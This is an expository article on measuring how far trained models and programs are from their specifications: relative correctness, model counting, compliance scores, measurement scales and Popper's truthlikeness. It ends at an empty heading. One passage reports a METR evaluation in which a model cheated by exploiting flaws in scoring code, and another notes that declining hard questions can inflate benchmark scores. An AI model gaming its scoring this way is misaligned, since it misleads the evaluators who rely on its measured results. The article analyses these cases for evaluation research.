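# Measuring how far a learned model is from its specified target, and ranking systems that are all partly wrong

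## What it means for a model to be close to its target

The distance between a trained model and its target is how much the model's outputs or beliefs differ from the ones people specified in advance. A model here is any trained system, such as a chatbot or a weather forecaster, and its target is also called its specification. Developers use such distances to rank systems and to decide whether a new version improves on an old one. The measures come from software engineering, statistics and the philosophy of science, and they can rank the same two systems differently.

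The ordinary notion of correctness cannot measure how close a model is to its target, because it has only two values. *Program Repair by Stepwise Correctness Enhancement* (Diallo, Ghardallou and Mili, 2016) notes that it divides candidate programs into correct and incorrect ones without distinguishing between programs in the same class. Few, if any, large trained systems are fully correct. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) reports tests of OpenAI's models on 596 prompts drawn from every policy section of the Model Spec, the document in which the company describes how it wants its models to behave. GPT-4o complied on 72% of the prompts, GPT-5 Thinking on 89%, and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking on 87%. When OpenAI revised the document in October 2026, it acknowledged that its current models do not yet fully reflect the new text, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at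 center of updated AI model guidelines*. None of these models fully meets the specification, so a yes-or-no test of correctness rates them all the same, though hardly anyone would call them equally good.

A model can satisfy parts of its specification. *BMMS* (Rhodes and Singer, 2026), a workshop paper from the company Confidential Core AI, reports no violations by Anthropic's model Claude Haiku on 88 prompts testing rules that Anthropic's published constitution marks as hard constraints. Across all the rulebooks in the study, though, the models scored between 0.55 and 0.88, where 1 would be full compliance. *SpecEval* (2025) reports a gap of nearly 20% between companies in how consistently their models follow the company's own guidelines. In *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, Chan asks developers to publish how closely their models adhere to such documents, which makes sense only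 if adherence comes in degrees.

### The forms a target can take

The simplest target lists the permitted outputs for each input, so it is formally a set of input–output pairs. *Programming Without Refining* (2018) uses a specification on the natural numbers that allows any output from *s*² to *s*³ for an input *s*. For the input 3, a program may return any number from 9 to 27, so 10 and 20 are both correct and 30 is wrong. A program's competence set is the set of inputs on which its output meets the specification. Inputs that the specification does not cover cannot count against the program.

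Other targets consist of one true answer. For example, the solar system has 8 planets, and any other number is wrong. The true answer can also be a long description that lists everything true about some question. Philosophers call closeness to this kind of target truthlikeness, or verisimilitude. Karl Popper was the first to try to define it.

Sometimes the target is a probability distribution rather than a single right answer. If a coin lands heads seven times in ten, the target is a probability of 0.7 for heads and 0.3 for tails. A model that gives heads 0.6 is off by some amount however the next toss lands. Language models learn from text with this kind of target, since many words can follow the same opening.

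The last form is a written text, such as the Model Spec. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes a version organised around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimisation. Such a text does not list the permitted outputs, so someone has to decide what it requires of each response, and that decision becomes part of the measurement.

A target of any form can be compared with either a system's outputs or its beliefs. If two forecasters both announce rain, one with a degree of belief of 0.55 and the other with 0.95, their outputs are identical, but the second forecaster's belief is closer to the truth if it rains, and the first's is closer if it stays dry. Which belief is best also depends on the form of the target. A degree of belief of 0.7 in heads is exactly right for the coin above, but a degree of belief of 0.7 that there are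 8 planets is too low, because the ideal there is 1.

### Closeness is not probability, confidence or vagueness

If someone asks how many planets there are, the answers 9 and 9 billion are both false, but 9 is much closer to the truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truthlikeness* (2001) starts from this case and adds that some truths are also closer to the whole truth than others, as "between 7 and 9" is closer than "0 or more". A falsehood may even do better than a truth: "exactly 9" is false, but it arguably tells an inquirer more about the true number than "either fewer or more than 9", which is true.

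Closeness to the truth is different from probability, which is the chance, given the evidence, that an answer is true. "0 or more" has the highest possible probability but is a poor approximation to the truth. No answer is closer to the truth than the exact one, 8, but it is less probable than any weaker truth it implies because it goes furthest beyond the evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Why truthlikeness is not probability or vagueness* attributes the confusion to treating seeming true, which depends on the evidence, as being similar to the truth, which depends on the facts.

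Someone who does not know the truth can still estimate how far an answer is from it, by averaging the answer's distance from each possible truth, weighted by probability. For example, an astronomer might have evidence that there are 7 planets with probability 0.3, 8 with probability 0.3 and 12 with probability 0.4. The expected distance from the truth is 0.3 × 5 + 0.3 × 4 = 2.7 for the answer 12, and 0.3 × 1 + 0.4 × 4 = 1.9 for the answer 8. An astronomer who wants to be near the truth should therefore say 8, even though 12 is more likely to be exactly right.

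Confidence is a property of the system that gives an answer, and it doesn't change how far the answer is from the truth. If two systems answer that nine planets orbit the Sun, one with near certainty and the other with hesitation, both answers are off by one. A measure that compares degrees of belief will still distinguish the two systems.

A claim is vague when its boundaries are unclear. "The solar system has few planets" is neither clearly true nor clearly false, because nothing settles how many count as few. "The solar system has 9 planets" is precise and clearly false, but it is closer to the whole truth than the vague claim. The encyclopedia gives the example of a man who is exactly 179 cm tall. The claim that he is 178 cm tall is clearly false, but it is closer to the truth than the vague claim that he is tall.

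### Distances and orders in a small example

Distance is easy to define for the number of planets, because numbers lie on a line. Most targets can't be ordered this way. Researchers who study truthlikeness test their proposals on a toy case with three features, which are whether the weather is hot, rainy and windy. Each feature can hold or fail, so there are eight complete ways the weather could be, called states. Suppose the truth is hot, rainy and windy, and three systems answer as follows.

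| | Heat | Rain | Wind | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | hot | rainy | windy | 0 |
| System A | cold | rainy | windy | 1 |
| System B | cold | dry | windy | 2 |
| System C | cold | dry | still | 3 |

Most people judge A to be closest to the truth and C furthest from it. Hamming distance, the number of features on which two states differ, gives the same result.

The Hamming distance is a metric. This means it is zero only between identical items, is the same in both directions, and obeys the triangle inequality, under which the direct distance between two items is never greater than the total distance through a third. For example, A and C differ on two features, and the distance through B is also 1 + 1 = 2.

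A divergence is also zero only for identical items, but it need not be symmetric or satisfy the triangle inequality. The squared difference between numbers violates the triangle inequality because it is 4 between 0 and 2, but only 1 between 0 and 1 and 1 between 1 and 2, for a total of 2. A penalty of two points for forecasting rain on a dry day and one point for forecasting a dry day when it rains is not symmetric.

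Unlike a distance, a similarity grows as items become more alike. If we measure similarity by counting agreements with the truth, it is 2 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C.

We can also rank systems without numbers, by treating one system as better than another if it gets right everything the other gets right, and something more. This is a partial order, a ranking that may leave some pairs unranked. It places A above B and B above C. Another system, D, answers hot, dry and still. D is right about heat, where A is wrong, but wrong about rain and wind, where A is right, so the partial order does not rank A and D against each other. Diallo and colleagues rank programs in this way by their competence sets. A program that is correct on inputs *a* and *b* ranks above a program that is correct only on *a* and above one that is correct only on *b*, but neither of those two ranks above the other.

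A total order ranks every pair, if ties are allowed. Counting errors produces a total order in which A, with one error, ranks ahead of D, with two, and D ties with B. The tie means that B and D are equally far from the truth, whereas the partial order leaves them unranked and so doesn't imply anything about which is closer or whether they are equally far.

### What follows from 0.8 against 0.4

If one system scores 0.8 for closeness to its target and another scores 0.4, the type of scale determines what a reader can infer from those numbers. The psychologist S. S. Stevens classified scales by which changes to the numbers preserve the information they carry. *Response to Moffat's Comment on "Towards Meaningful Statements in IR Evaluation"* (Ferrante, Ferro and Fuhr, 2022) applies his classification to scores for search engines.

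On an ordinal scale, only the order of the scores is meaningful, so any transformation that preserves the order gives an equally valid scale. Squaring scores of 0.8 and 0.4, for example, gives 0.64 and 0.16. The first system still ranks higher, but its score is now four times the other's instead of twice, so neither ratio is meaningful. Averages are unreliable for the same reason. A system that scores 0.1 and 0.8 on two tasks has a mean of 0.45 and ranks below one that scores 0.5 on both. After squaring, the means are 0.325 and 0.25, and the first system ranks higher.

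On an interval scale, differences between scores are also meaningful. The only permitted changes are multiplying every score by the same positive number and adding the same constant, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. If the scores are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8, the second gap is twice the first, and it remains so after any permitted change. Systems can therefore be ranked by their average scores. But calling one system "twice as close" as another is still not meaningful, just as it is not meaningful to call 20 °C "twice as hot" as 10 °C, because the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50. Ratios need a ratio scale, such as length or a plain count, where zero means none of the thing being measured. *Towards Meaningful Statements in IR Evaluation* (2021) gives the general rule that a statement about measurements is meaningful if no permitted change of scale can alter whether it is true.

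Researchers disagree about how to tell whether a score has an interval scale. Search-engine researchers often use the reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the first useful result comes at the top of the list, 1/2 if it comes second and 1/3 if it comes third. In a comment, Moffat argues that such a score is an interval scale for any group of users whose experience it matches, even if its values are unevenly spaced. Ferrante and colleagues reply that an interval scale needs equally spaced steps in the thing measured. On either view, treating reciprocal rank as an interval scale requires evidence from outside the numbers that moving a result from second place to first is worth three times as much as moving it from third to second.

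Compliance scores for chatbots rarely come with such evidence. If 0.8 and 0.4 are shares of prompts passed, the first system passed twice as many prompts, but it is twice as close to its specification only if every prompt represents an equal portion of what the specification requires. Guo and Wolfe warn that their percentages weight prompts neither by importance nor by how often such cases arise in use, and they recommend comparing models with one another rather than relying on the absolute figures. Rhodes and Singer make a similar assumption when they count a violation as 1 and a marginal response as 0.5, which places a marginal response exactly halfway between compliance and violation. They also had two further AI models re-grade stored responses. A single system's score varied by as much as 0.22 depending on the grader, but each new grader reversed only one pair from the original ranking,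 two systems 0.02 apart. In that study the order deserves more trust than the levels, though graders that share a blind spot would also agree on the order.

### What fixes a measure, and which pairs it can rank

Two questions apply to any measure of closeness. The first is which facts about the target and which choices by the person measuring determine its values. The second is which pairs of systems it can rank.

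In the weather example, counting errors ranks every pair of systems, but it assumes that heat, rain and wind matter equally. If an error about heat counts for three points and the other errors count for one each, A's single error scores 3 and D's two errors score 2, so D ranks closer to the target than A. The order of A, B and C is the same under any positive weights, because B repeats A's error and adds another, and C repeats B's errors and adds another. Those are the pairs that the partial order could rank without weights. A and D have no errors in common, so which of them ranks closer depends on the weights chosen.

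## Counting the inputs on which a system is right

Ali Mili, a computer scientist at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, and his co-authors have developed the partial order on competence sets into a theory of program repair. Most software contains many faults, so removing one usually leaves the program incorrect. Khaireddine, Zakharchenko and colleagues (2023), in *Toward a theory of program repair*, argue that a repair should count as a success if it makes the program more correct, even if not fully correct.

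### Ranking programs without numbers

One program is more correct than another, relative to a specification, if its competence set (the inputs on which it is right) includes the other's. Because the two sets can be equal, "more correct" here means "at least as correct". A program is strictly more correct if it is also right on an input where the other is not. Karl Popper's ordering of theories looks similar but compares their true and false consequences.

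Khaireddine and colleagues illustrate the definition with programs that change two whole numbers, *x* and *y*. The specification requires the product of their final values to lie between *x*² and 2*x*², using the starting value of *x*. Four of their programs behave as follows.

| | Final values of *x* and *y* | Product | Starting values of *x* on which it is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program 1 | 2*x* and 0 | 0 | 0 |
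| Program 2 | 2*x* and 1 | 2*x* | 0, 1, 2 |
| Program 3 | 2*x* and 2 | 4*x* | 0, 2, 3, 4 |
| Program 4 | *x*² and 2 | 2*x*² | all |

Programs 2 and 3 are more correct than Program 1. Neither ranks above the other, because only Program 2 is right when *x* is 1 and only Program 3 is right when *x* is 3 or 4. Program 4 is fully correct and ranks above the rest.

A fully correct program always ranks at the top, because its competence set contains every input that the specification covers. The ranking is reflexive and transitive, because every set includes itself, and a set that includes a second set also includes any set that the second includes. Different programs can have the same competence set, so strictly speaking the partial order is over competence sets, and programs with equal sets rank equally.

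A more correct program can give different outputs from the program it improves on, even where both are right. When *x* is 0, for example, Program 1 leaves *y* at 0 and Program 2 leaves it at 1, and both are correct. Khaireddine and colleagues therefore criticise regression testing, which accepts a repair only if it preserves the old program's correct behaviour, for rejecting some improvements. They also criticise repair tools that rank candidates by the tests they pass. Such a score ranks every pair of programs, including pairs like Programs 2 and 3, so a higher score does not prove that a program is more correct.

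Relative correctness compares programs by what they do, so a program one edit away from full correctness can fail to rank above one that needs two. In another example from the same paper, a program should add up entries 1 to *N* of a list, but it adds up entries 0 to *N* − 1. Its total is right only if entry 0 equals entry *N*. If only the starting point is corrected, the total is right only if entry *N* is 0. If only the end point is corrected, the total is right only if entry 0 is 0. None of these three competence sets includes another, so neither half-repaired program ranks above the original.

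The order also depends on the specification. Khaireddine and colleagues prove that one program is more correct than another under every specification exactly when the first refines the second. For programs that give at most one output per input, this means the first gives the same output wherever the second gives one, and may give outputs on further inputs. The first then reproduces all of the second's correct outputs, whatever the specification. The converse follows from using the second program's own behaviour as the specification. The second is then correct wherever it gives an output, so the first can be more correct only if it gives the same outputs on those inputs.

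Refinement is a much stronger requirement than being more correct under one specification. Diallo, Ghardallou and colleagues (2016), in *Program Derivation by Correctness Enhancements*, consider a specification that requires only that *x* become *x* + *y*. One program repeatedly adds 1 to *x* and subtracts 1 from *y* until *y* is 0. Another sets *x* to *x* + *y* and leaves *y* unchanged. The second is as correct as the first but does not refine it, because it does not set *y* to 0. Benabdelali, Labed Jilani and colleagues (2018), in *Programming Without Refinement*, connect the two notions by removing from each program's behaviour whatever the specification does not require. One program is more correct than another exactly when what remains of the first refines what remains of the second.

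Without a specification, one system ranks above another only if it copies everything the other does, including its mistakes. This will almost never be true of two separately trained models.

### Programs whose output varies, or never arrives

Language models usually sample their answers, so the same prompt can produce different outputs on different runs. Diallo and colleagues extend relative correctness to programs with several possible outputs for an input. An input now belongs to the competence set if at least one of the possible outputs is permitted. To be more correct than *P*, a program *P*′ must satisfy two conditions:

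- The competence set of *P*′ includes that of *P*.
- On inputs in the competence set of *P*, any forbidden output that *P*′ can give is one that *P* can also give.

In their example, the permitted outputs for input 2 are 1, 2 and 3. *P* may return 0 or 1, and *P*′ may return 0 or 3. Each can return one permitted output and the forbidden output 0, so *P*′ is as correct as *P* on this input. *P*′ can also return a permitted output on two inputs where *P* cannot, which makes it strictly more correct overall.

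This definition ignores how often each output occurs. A model that gives a permitted answer once in 1,000 runs has the same competence set as one that gives it 999 times in 1,000. Unless developers restrict the sampling, a language model gives every possible text some probability, so all such models would be equally correct. Under a more useful definition for sampled outputs, one model is at least as good as another if, on every input, it is at least as likely to give a permitted output.

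A program may also produce no output. Computer scientists call a program totally correct if it finishes with a permitted output on every input that the specification covers, and partially correct if its output is permitted whenever it finishes. *Subsumption, Correctness and Relative Correctness* (AlBlwi, Marsit and colleagues, 2024) ranks programs under both standards by comparing the sets of inputs on which they fail. Under partial correctness, a program can rise in the ranking by failing to finish on inputs it used to get wrong. A benchmark that scores only the questions a system answers has the same weakness, since a system can raise its score by declining questions it would get wrong.

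### Adding weights to the inputs

We can turn a competence set into a score by giving each input a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and summing the weights of the inputs in the set. If the weights are the probabilities of meeting each input in use, the score is the probability of a correct output, which software engineers call reliability. The error rate is 1 minus the score. Weights can also reflect how serious an error on each input would be. A pass rate on written rules is a score of this kind, with equal weights on the prompts.

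Khaireddine and colleagues prove that a more correct program is at least as reliable under every probability distribution over the inputs. They add that a program may be more reliable without being more correct, because it may be right on the inputs that occur more often. This can happen under some distributions but not all. If *P* is right on an input where *P*′ is wrong, a distribution that puts all its weight on that input gives *P* a reliability of 1 and *P*′ a reliability of 0. *P*′ is therefore at least as reliable as *P* under every distribution exactly when its competence set includes that of *P*.

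A less extreme weighting also separates them. If the input has any weight above one half, *P* scores more than one half and *P*′ scores less.

Suppose there are ten inputs and three systems. In the last column, inputs 9 and 10 have a weight of 0.25 each, and the other eight have a weight of 0.0625 each.

| | Right on inputs | Score with equal weights | Score with half the weight on 9 and 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
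| *P* | 1 to 6 | 0.6 | 0.375 |
| *P*′ | 1 to 8 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| *Q* | 4 to 10 | 0.7 | 0.8125 |

*P*′ never ranks below *P*, whatever the weights, but it can rank below *Q*. *P*′ alone is right on inputs 1 to 3 and *Q* alone is right on inputs 9 and 10, so *P*′ ranks above *Q* only if inputs 1 to 3 together weigh more than inputs 9 and 10. If the other eight inputs share the remaining weight evenly, the two systems tie when inputs 9 and 10 together have 3/11 of the weight, or about 27%. With equal weights they have 20%, so a fairly small change in how people use the systems would reverse the ranking.

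Nested competence sets become rare as the number of inputs grows. If each of two systems is right on each input with probability one half, independently, the probability that the first system's set includes the second's is (3/4)ⁿ for *n* inputs. The chance of inclusion in either direction is about 11% for ten inputs and less than one in a trillion for a hundred. Real systems tend to find the same inputs hard, which makes nesting more likely than this, but most comparisons between large models still require weights on the inputs. Combining several scores into one raises the same difficulty.

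### Counting over the whole input space

A test set estimates a system's score on the distribution that the test inputs came from. If the input space is finite and the specification is a logical formula, a computer can sometimes count exactly how many inputs the system gets right. This is an application of model counting, the problem of finding how many assignments of values make a formula true. "Model" here is the logician's term for such an assignment, not a trained model.

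*A Study of the Learnability of Relational Properties* (Usman, Wang and colleagues, 2020) introduced MCML, a method that applies model counting to decision trees. A decision tree classifies an input through a series of yes-or-no questions. In this study, each input is a square table of ones and zeros that describes a relation between a few objects, such as which people in a group trust which others. The tree has to decide whether the relation has some property, such as transitivity. In the trust example, transitivity would require that if Ann trusts Bob and Bob trusts Carl, then Ann trusts Carl.

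MCML starts with a formula that is true exactly when the relation has the property, then turns the tree into a second formula. An input follows a path through the tree when it meets every condition on that path. MCML therefore joins the conditions on each path with "and", then joins the paths that end in "yes" with "or". The resulting formula is true exactly when the tree outputs "yes". Combining the two formulas, with "not" where necessary, gives four counts.

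| | The tree answers yes | The tree answers no |
|---|---|---|
| The property holds | true positives | false negatives |
| The property does not hold | false positives | true negatives |

Accuracy is the share of all inputs that the tree classifies correctly. Precision is the share of its "yes" outputs that are correct, and recall is the share of inputs with the property for which it outputs "yes". Suppose a tree with two inputs outputs "yes" when both are on or both are off, but the property holds only when both are on. Of the four possible inputs, one is a true positive, one is a false positive and two are true negatives. The accuracy is 0.75, the precision 0.5 and the recall 1.

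The method can also count the inputs on which two trees disagree, without a formula for the property. The share of such inputs is a distance between the trees, but it doesn't show which of them is closer to the target. With a formula for the property, one could test relative correctness by searching for an input on which the first tree is right and the second wrong. If none exists, the second tree is at least as correct as the first. This search is generally easier than counting all such inputs.

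### The gap between test sets and the whole space

Usman and colleagues studied 16 properties and six kinds of classifier. For each property, they generated every positive example up to a chosen number of objects and drew an equal number of negative examples at random. In one setting, their software removed many of the examples that differed only in how the objects were numbered, a step known as symmetry breaking. All the classifiers did well on held-out test data, with an accuracy of at least 0.92 on most properties even when trained on 1% of the examples.

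The researchers then counted the errors of decision trees over the whole input space. A tree trained to recognise partial orders had a precision of 0.9936 on the test set and 0.0059 over the whole space. Precision was close to zero for 12 of the 15 properties for which the counting finished. Accuracy and recall stayed high, at 0.9675 and 0.9991 for partial orders. The two properties with perfect scores, reflexivity and irreflexivity, depend only on the diagonal of the table, which shows whether each object is related to itself.

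Much of the gap between the test results and those for the whole space arises because half of the test examples were positive, while very few inputs in the whole space are. This explanation is simpler than Usman and colleagues' conclusion that the trees had probably learned patterns that did not generalise beyond the data. The effect is clearest in a second experiment, without symmetry breaking, where precision for partial orders was 0.9879 on the test set and 0.2407 over the whole space. The test results imply that the tree wrongly accepted about 1.2% of negative examples. For partial orders, the experiment used relations between five objects, the smallest number that gives at least 90,000 positive examples. About 1 in 250 of these relations is a partial order. Out of 250 random relations, the tree should therefore accept about one partial order and three relations that are not, for a precision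 of about 0.25. This is close to the measured figure, although the calculation assumes that the tree is no worse outside the test set than on it.

The proportion of positive examples in the training data also affects precision over the whole space. Usman and colleagues trained trees to recognise antisymmetric relations, in which no two different objects are related in both directions. Training on 99 positive examples for every negative one gave a precision of 0.98 on the test set but 0.19 over the whole space. Training on 99 negative examples for every positive one, which is close to the ratio they give for the whole space, gave 1.00 on the test set and 0.97 over the whole space.

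Recall is better evidence of a failure to generalise, because it does not depend on how common positive examples are. The partial-order tree trained with symmetry breaking had a recall of 0.9990 on the test set but only 0.3435 over the whole space, which includes the renumbered copies. The tree had not learned that renumbering the objects leaves the property unchanged.

Counting over the whole space therefore removes sampling error, but it also gives every possible input equal weight, which few users would choose. A classifier that checks the data inside a running program receives only the relations the program creates, and these may include far more partial orders than a random collection would. Whether 0.99 or 0.24 better describes its precision depends on where people use it.

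### Comparing trees with neural networks

*QuantifyML* (Usman, Gopinath and Păsăreanu, 2021) extended the method to neural networks and to trees with more than two possible verdicts. It translates a trained model into a C program, which a program checker turns into a formula for the counter. This translation introduces extra variables, so the counter has to count solutions that differ only in those variables as one.

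Counting errors over the whole input space can distinguish systems that tie on a test set. On relations between four objects, a decision tree and a neural network trained to recognise strict orders both had a test accuracy of 0.9545 and a precision of 0.92. Over all 65,536 inputs, the tree's accuracy was 0.9721 and the network's was 0.9409, so the network made about twice as many errors. The test scores would fit a test set of 44 examples on which each model made two errors, so a larger sample might also have revealed the difference. The counts don't establish that the tree is more correct in Mili's sense, because the network may be right on some inputs where the tree is wrong.

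Counting can also reveal errors in regions that a test set barely covers. The same researchers trained a small network to imitate ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, and checked it against nine safety properties. The network satisfied one property on all 228 relevant test inputs, but on only 73.56% of the relevant input space. For another property, the test set contained no relevant inputs, and the count showed that the network never satisfied it.

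One result in the paper casts doubt on some of its counts. For each of ten images of handwritten digits, the researchers measured how often a decision tree still gave the right answer after small changes to the pixels. For an image of a 4, the tree was right 99.99% of the time according to the count, but only 63.58% of the time on 10,000 random changes. The difference is too large to be sampling error, so either the count was wrong or the samples came from a different set of images.

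### What counting costs, and what scales now

Model counting is #P-complete, which means that no efficient general method is known, though some large cases are still feasible. Usman, Wang and colleagues obtained results for 12 properties within 10 seconds each, but the count for equivalence relations between 20 objects, with 2⁴⁰⁰ possible inputs, timed out. QuantifyML could not analyse neural networks with more than 16 input features on the relational tasks, and it failed on a network for handwritten digits even with 10% of the pixels held constant to reduce the problem. Both methods also need a formula that gives the right answer for every input, and for most tasks nobody has one. QuantifyML can check weaker requirements instead, such as whether small changes to an image leave its classification the same.

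Approximate counting can be much faster than exact counting. An approximate counter returns a number that, with a chosen probability, is within a chosen factor of the true count. When Usman, Wang and colleagues counted the equivalence relations themselves, without a tree, an exact counter took 351.1 seconds to find 10,946 under symmetry breaking. An approximate counter took 17.8 seconds to return 11,264, an error of about 3%. Shaw and Meel (2024), in *Model Counting in the Wild*, tested six counters on 2,262 problems from 11 fields, with an hour for each. Each of 2,106 problems was solved by at least one counter. The neural networks in that collection were binarised, which simplifies their arithmetic and makes them much easier to express as formulas.

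Work from 2025 and 2026 has extended exact and guaranteed methods, mostly to systems far smaller than current language models. *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles* (2026) describes XCount, a counter for groups of decision trees that vote on an answer. It ran faster and handled larger problems than general-purpose counters, with negligible error in most of the cases it solved. For neural networks, *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (2025) notes that finding all inputs that lead to a given output is at least as hard as model counting, and that methods with full guarantees still scale poorly. *Statistical Runtime Verification for LLMs via Robustness Estimation* (2025) likewise states that measuring exactly how often small changes to an input cause errors is often intractable for large networks.

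Some newer methods weight inputs by a probability distribution instead of equally. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) assumes that inputs follow a normal distribution and divides the input space into regions where the network is either always safe or always unsafe. The probabilities of the regions found so far give a guaranteed range for the probability that the network is safe, and any regions still unclassified widen that range.

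Guarantees are now available for a language model's responses to single prompts. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) calculates bounds on the probability that a response has some property, such as being safe. The method explores a tree of partial responses and tracks how much probability it has not yet examined. For example, if the safe responses found so far have a total probability of 0.6 and the unsafe ones 0.1, the probability of a safe response must lie between 0.6 and 0.9. In tests on five language models, the method certified prompts as risky up to 7.6 times as often as a sampling-based method did, with less computation.

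Bounds of this kind can rank two sampled systems on one prompt with certainty if the lower bound for one is above the upper bound for the other. There are far too many prompts to cover them all this way. Wadhwa and colleagues therefore extend their results to distributions of prompts, with statistical guarantees, but this again requires choosing which prompts matter and how much.

### When the specification leaves out what matters

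All these methods assume that someone has settled which outputs are correct. In June 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measured the time horizon of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. A time horizon is the length of task that a system completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR obtained 11.3 hours, about 71 hours or over 270 hours, depending on how it scored runs in which the model cheated.

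The model's behaviour is the same in all three cases. A run that exploits a flaw in the scoring code is a success if the specification permits any output that passes the automatic scoring, but a failure if it requires the model to solve the task as intended. The choice of specification changes the competence set, so reweighting the tasks cannot settle which one to use. The choice can also reverse a ranking. A rival that had a 30-hour horizon and never cheated would rank above GPT-5.6 Sol on the lowest figure and below it on the other two.

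Leaving out the runs with cheating does not avoid the problem, because a model could improve its score by cheating on tasks it would otherwise fail. In this way the rule resembles partial correctness. METR had also warned in May 2026 that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so the two larger figures are poor estimates of how long a task the model can handle. The spread still shows how much the measured horizon depends on the scoring rule.

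In other cases the specification is clear but requires too little. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained models on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in New York City. Given the start of a route, the models almost always proposed a legal next turn. If the specification requires only a legal turn, their competence sets covered nearly every input. But the street map the researchers reconstructed from the models' outputs was incoherent and included streets that could not exist.

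Both findings can hold because many different maps allow the same next turn. In a city where drivers can go straight at almost every junction, a system that always answers "straight" will nearly always be right without knowing anything about the streets. Vafa and colleagues therefore compared the models' outputs across pairs of routes. A model should accept the same continuations after two routes that end at the same junction and have the same destination, and it should distinguish between routes that lead to different situations. The models often failed these tests, and their directions became much less reliable when the researchers added detours.

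The usual specification defines correctness for each input separately, so it cannot include a requirement that two outputs agree. Counting can include such a requirement if someone thinks to use a different specification, in which each input is a pair of routes. A model that is right on almost all individual routes may then be wrong on many pairs.

A later paper by some of the same researchers, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), describes a similar case in physics. A model trained on planetary orbits predicted the planets' paths accurately, but when the researchers adapted it to predict the forces on the planets, its answers did not follow Newton's law of gravitation. The model would have scored highly on a count of accurate orbit predictions, although it had not learned a law that it could apply to a related task.

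## Counting true and false consequences

A law of physics has consequences for many different tasks, so we can also compare systems by everything that follows from their assertions. If a system asserts "it is cold and rainy", the consequences include "it is rainy" and "it is rainy or windy". Logicians call a set of statements a theory if it contains everything that follows from it. Popper compared scientific theories in this way, and the same method applies to a trained model as long as its assertions are consistent. In standard logic every statement follows from a contradiction, so the consequences of inconsistent assertions would include every truth and every falsehood.

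### Popper's definition

Popper believed science aims at the truth and progresses towards it, although its theories are probably all false. These views are consistent only if some false theories are closer to the truth than others. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his early work implied that inquiry progresses only by refuting theories, which does not explain how replacing one false theory with another could be progress.

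The target in Popper's definition is the set of all true statements in some language. The consequences of a theory *A* divide into its true consequences, True(*A*), and its false ones, False(*A*). A theory *A* is at least as close to the truth as a theory *B* if

True(*A*) ⊇ True(*B*) and False(*A*) ⊆ False(*B*).

The first condition means that *A* has all of *B*'s true consequences, and the second means that *A* has no false consequences that *B* lacks. *A* is closer to the truth than *B* if it also has a true consequence that *B* lacks, or lacks a false consequence that *B* has.

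The definition works well for true theories. "Rainy and windy" is closer to the truth than "rainy", because it implies everything that "rainy" implies and more. The whole truth ranks highest. Logical truths, such as "it is rainy or it is not", rank lowest among the truths because they are true whatever the weather. A true theory that implies more is therefore closer to the whole truth, even though it is less probable. This suited Popper, who preferred bold theories to probable ones.

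Scientists could also have evidence about which theory is closer to the truth without knowing the whole truth. Mapping Ignorance's *Closer to the truth (1)* describes two theories, *A* and *B*, that experiments have refuted. If every experiment that refutes *A* also refutes *B*, and *A* makes some correct predictions that *B* does not, the results are evidence that *A* is closer to the truth.

### The Tichý–Miller theorem

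In 1974 Pavel Tichý and David Miller independently proved that, on Popper's definition, no false theory is closer to the truth than any other theory. According to *Popper on Truthlikeness* (Oddie, 1986), Carl Hempel had proved a slightly more restricted result in 1970 but did not publish it. The proof below follows *Why Popper's definition of truthlikeness fails* (Oddie and Cevolani, 2022).

Suppose *A* is false, so that it has at least one false consequence, *f*. To be closer to the truth than *B*, *A* must either have a true consequence that *B* lacks, without adding a false one, or lack a false consequence that *B* has, without losing a true one.

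Suppose first that *A* implies a truth *t* that *B* does not imply. Since *A* implies both *t* and *f*, it implies "*t* and *f*", which is false because *f* is false. *B* does not imply "*t* and *f*", because it would then imply *t*. *A* therefore has a false consequence that *B* lacks. In symbols, with ∧ for "and":

*t* ∧ *f* ∈ False(*A*), but *t* ∧ *f* ∉ False(*B*).

Now suppose that *B* implies a falsehood *g* that *A* does not imply. Consider the statement "if *f* then *g*". In standard logic, such a statement is false only if its first part is true and its second part is false, so this one is true. *B* implies it, because *B* implies *g*. *A* does not, because *A* implies *f*, and the two together would give *g*. *B* therefore has a true consequence that *A* lacks. In symbols, with → for "if … then":

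*f* → *g* ∈ True(*B*), but *f* → *g* ∉ True(*A*).

Both steps apply to the weather example, where the weather is actually hot, rainy and windy. System A answers cold, rainy and windy, and system B answers cold, dry and windy. A correctly implies "rainy", but it also implies the falsehood "cold and rainy", which B does not. Because A avoids B's false claim "dry", it also lacks B's consequence "if it is cold, it is dry", which is true only because it is not cold.

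Comparing the numbers of consequences instead of the sets does not help. Three features give eight states and 256 statements that differ in meaning, one for each set of states. A, B and C each imply 128 of these statements, 64 true and 64 false. C, which is wrong about heat, rain and wind, therefore ties with A, which is wrong only about heat.

Popper's definition can still rank a true theory above a false one. For example, it ranks the true part of a false theory as closer to the truth than the whole theory. But it cannot rank false theories against one another, which is what Popper needed it to do.

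### Why competence sets escape the collapse

Relative correctness, the ordering of programs by their competence sets, has much the same form as Popper's definition but can rank programs that are all partly wrong. It can do this because inputs are separate items, so a program that is right on one input and wrong on another does not thereby get a third input wrong. Consequences do combine in this way. If "cold" is true and "rainy" is false, then "cold and rainy" is another false consequence.

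This way of avoiding the problem depends on which inputs the specification lists. If a test covers only heat, rain and wind, A still ranks above B and B above C.

Now suppose the test asks about all 256 statements, including "Is it cold and rainy?" A wrongly says yes. B correctly says no, but only because it is mistaken about the rain. Each system answers 128 questions correctly, and no competence set includes another. A benchmark with many compound questions could therefore miss a difference that three simple questions would show.

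### Counting only the true consequences

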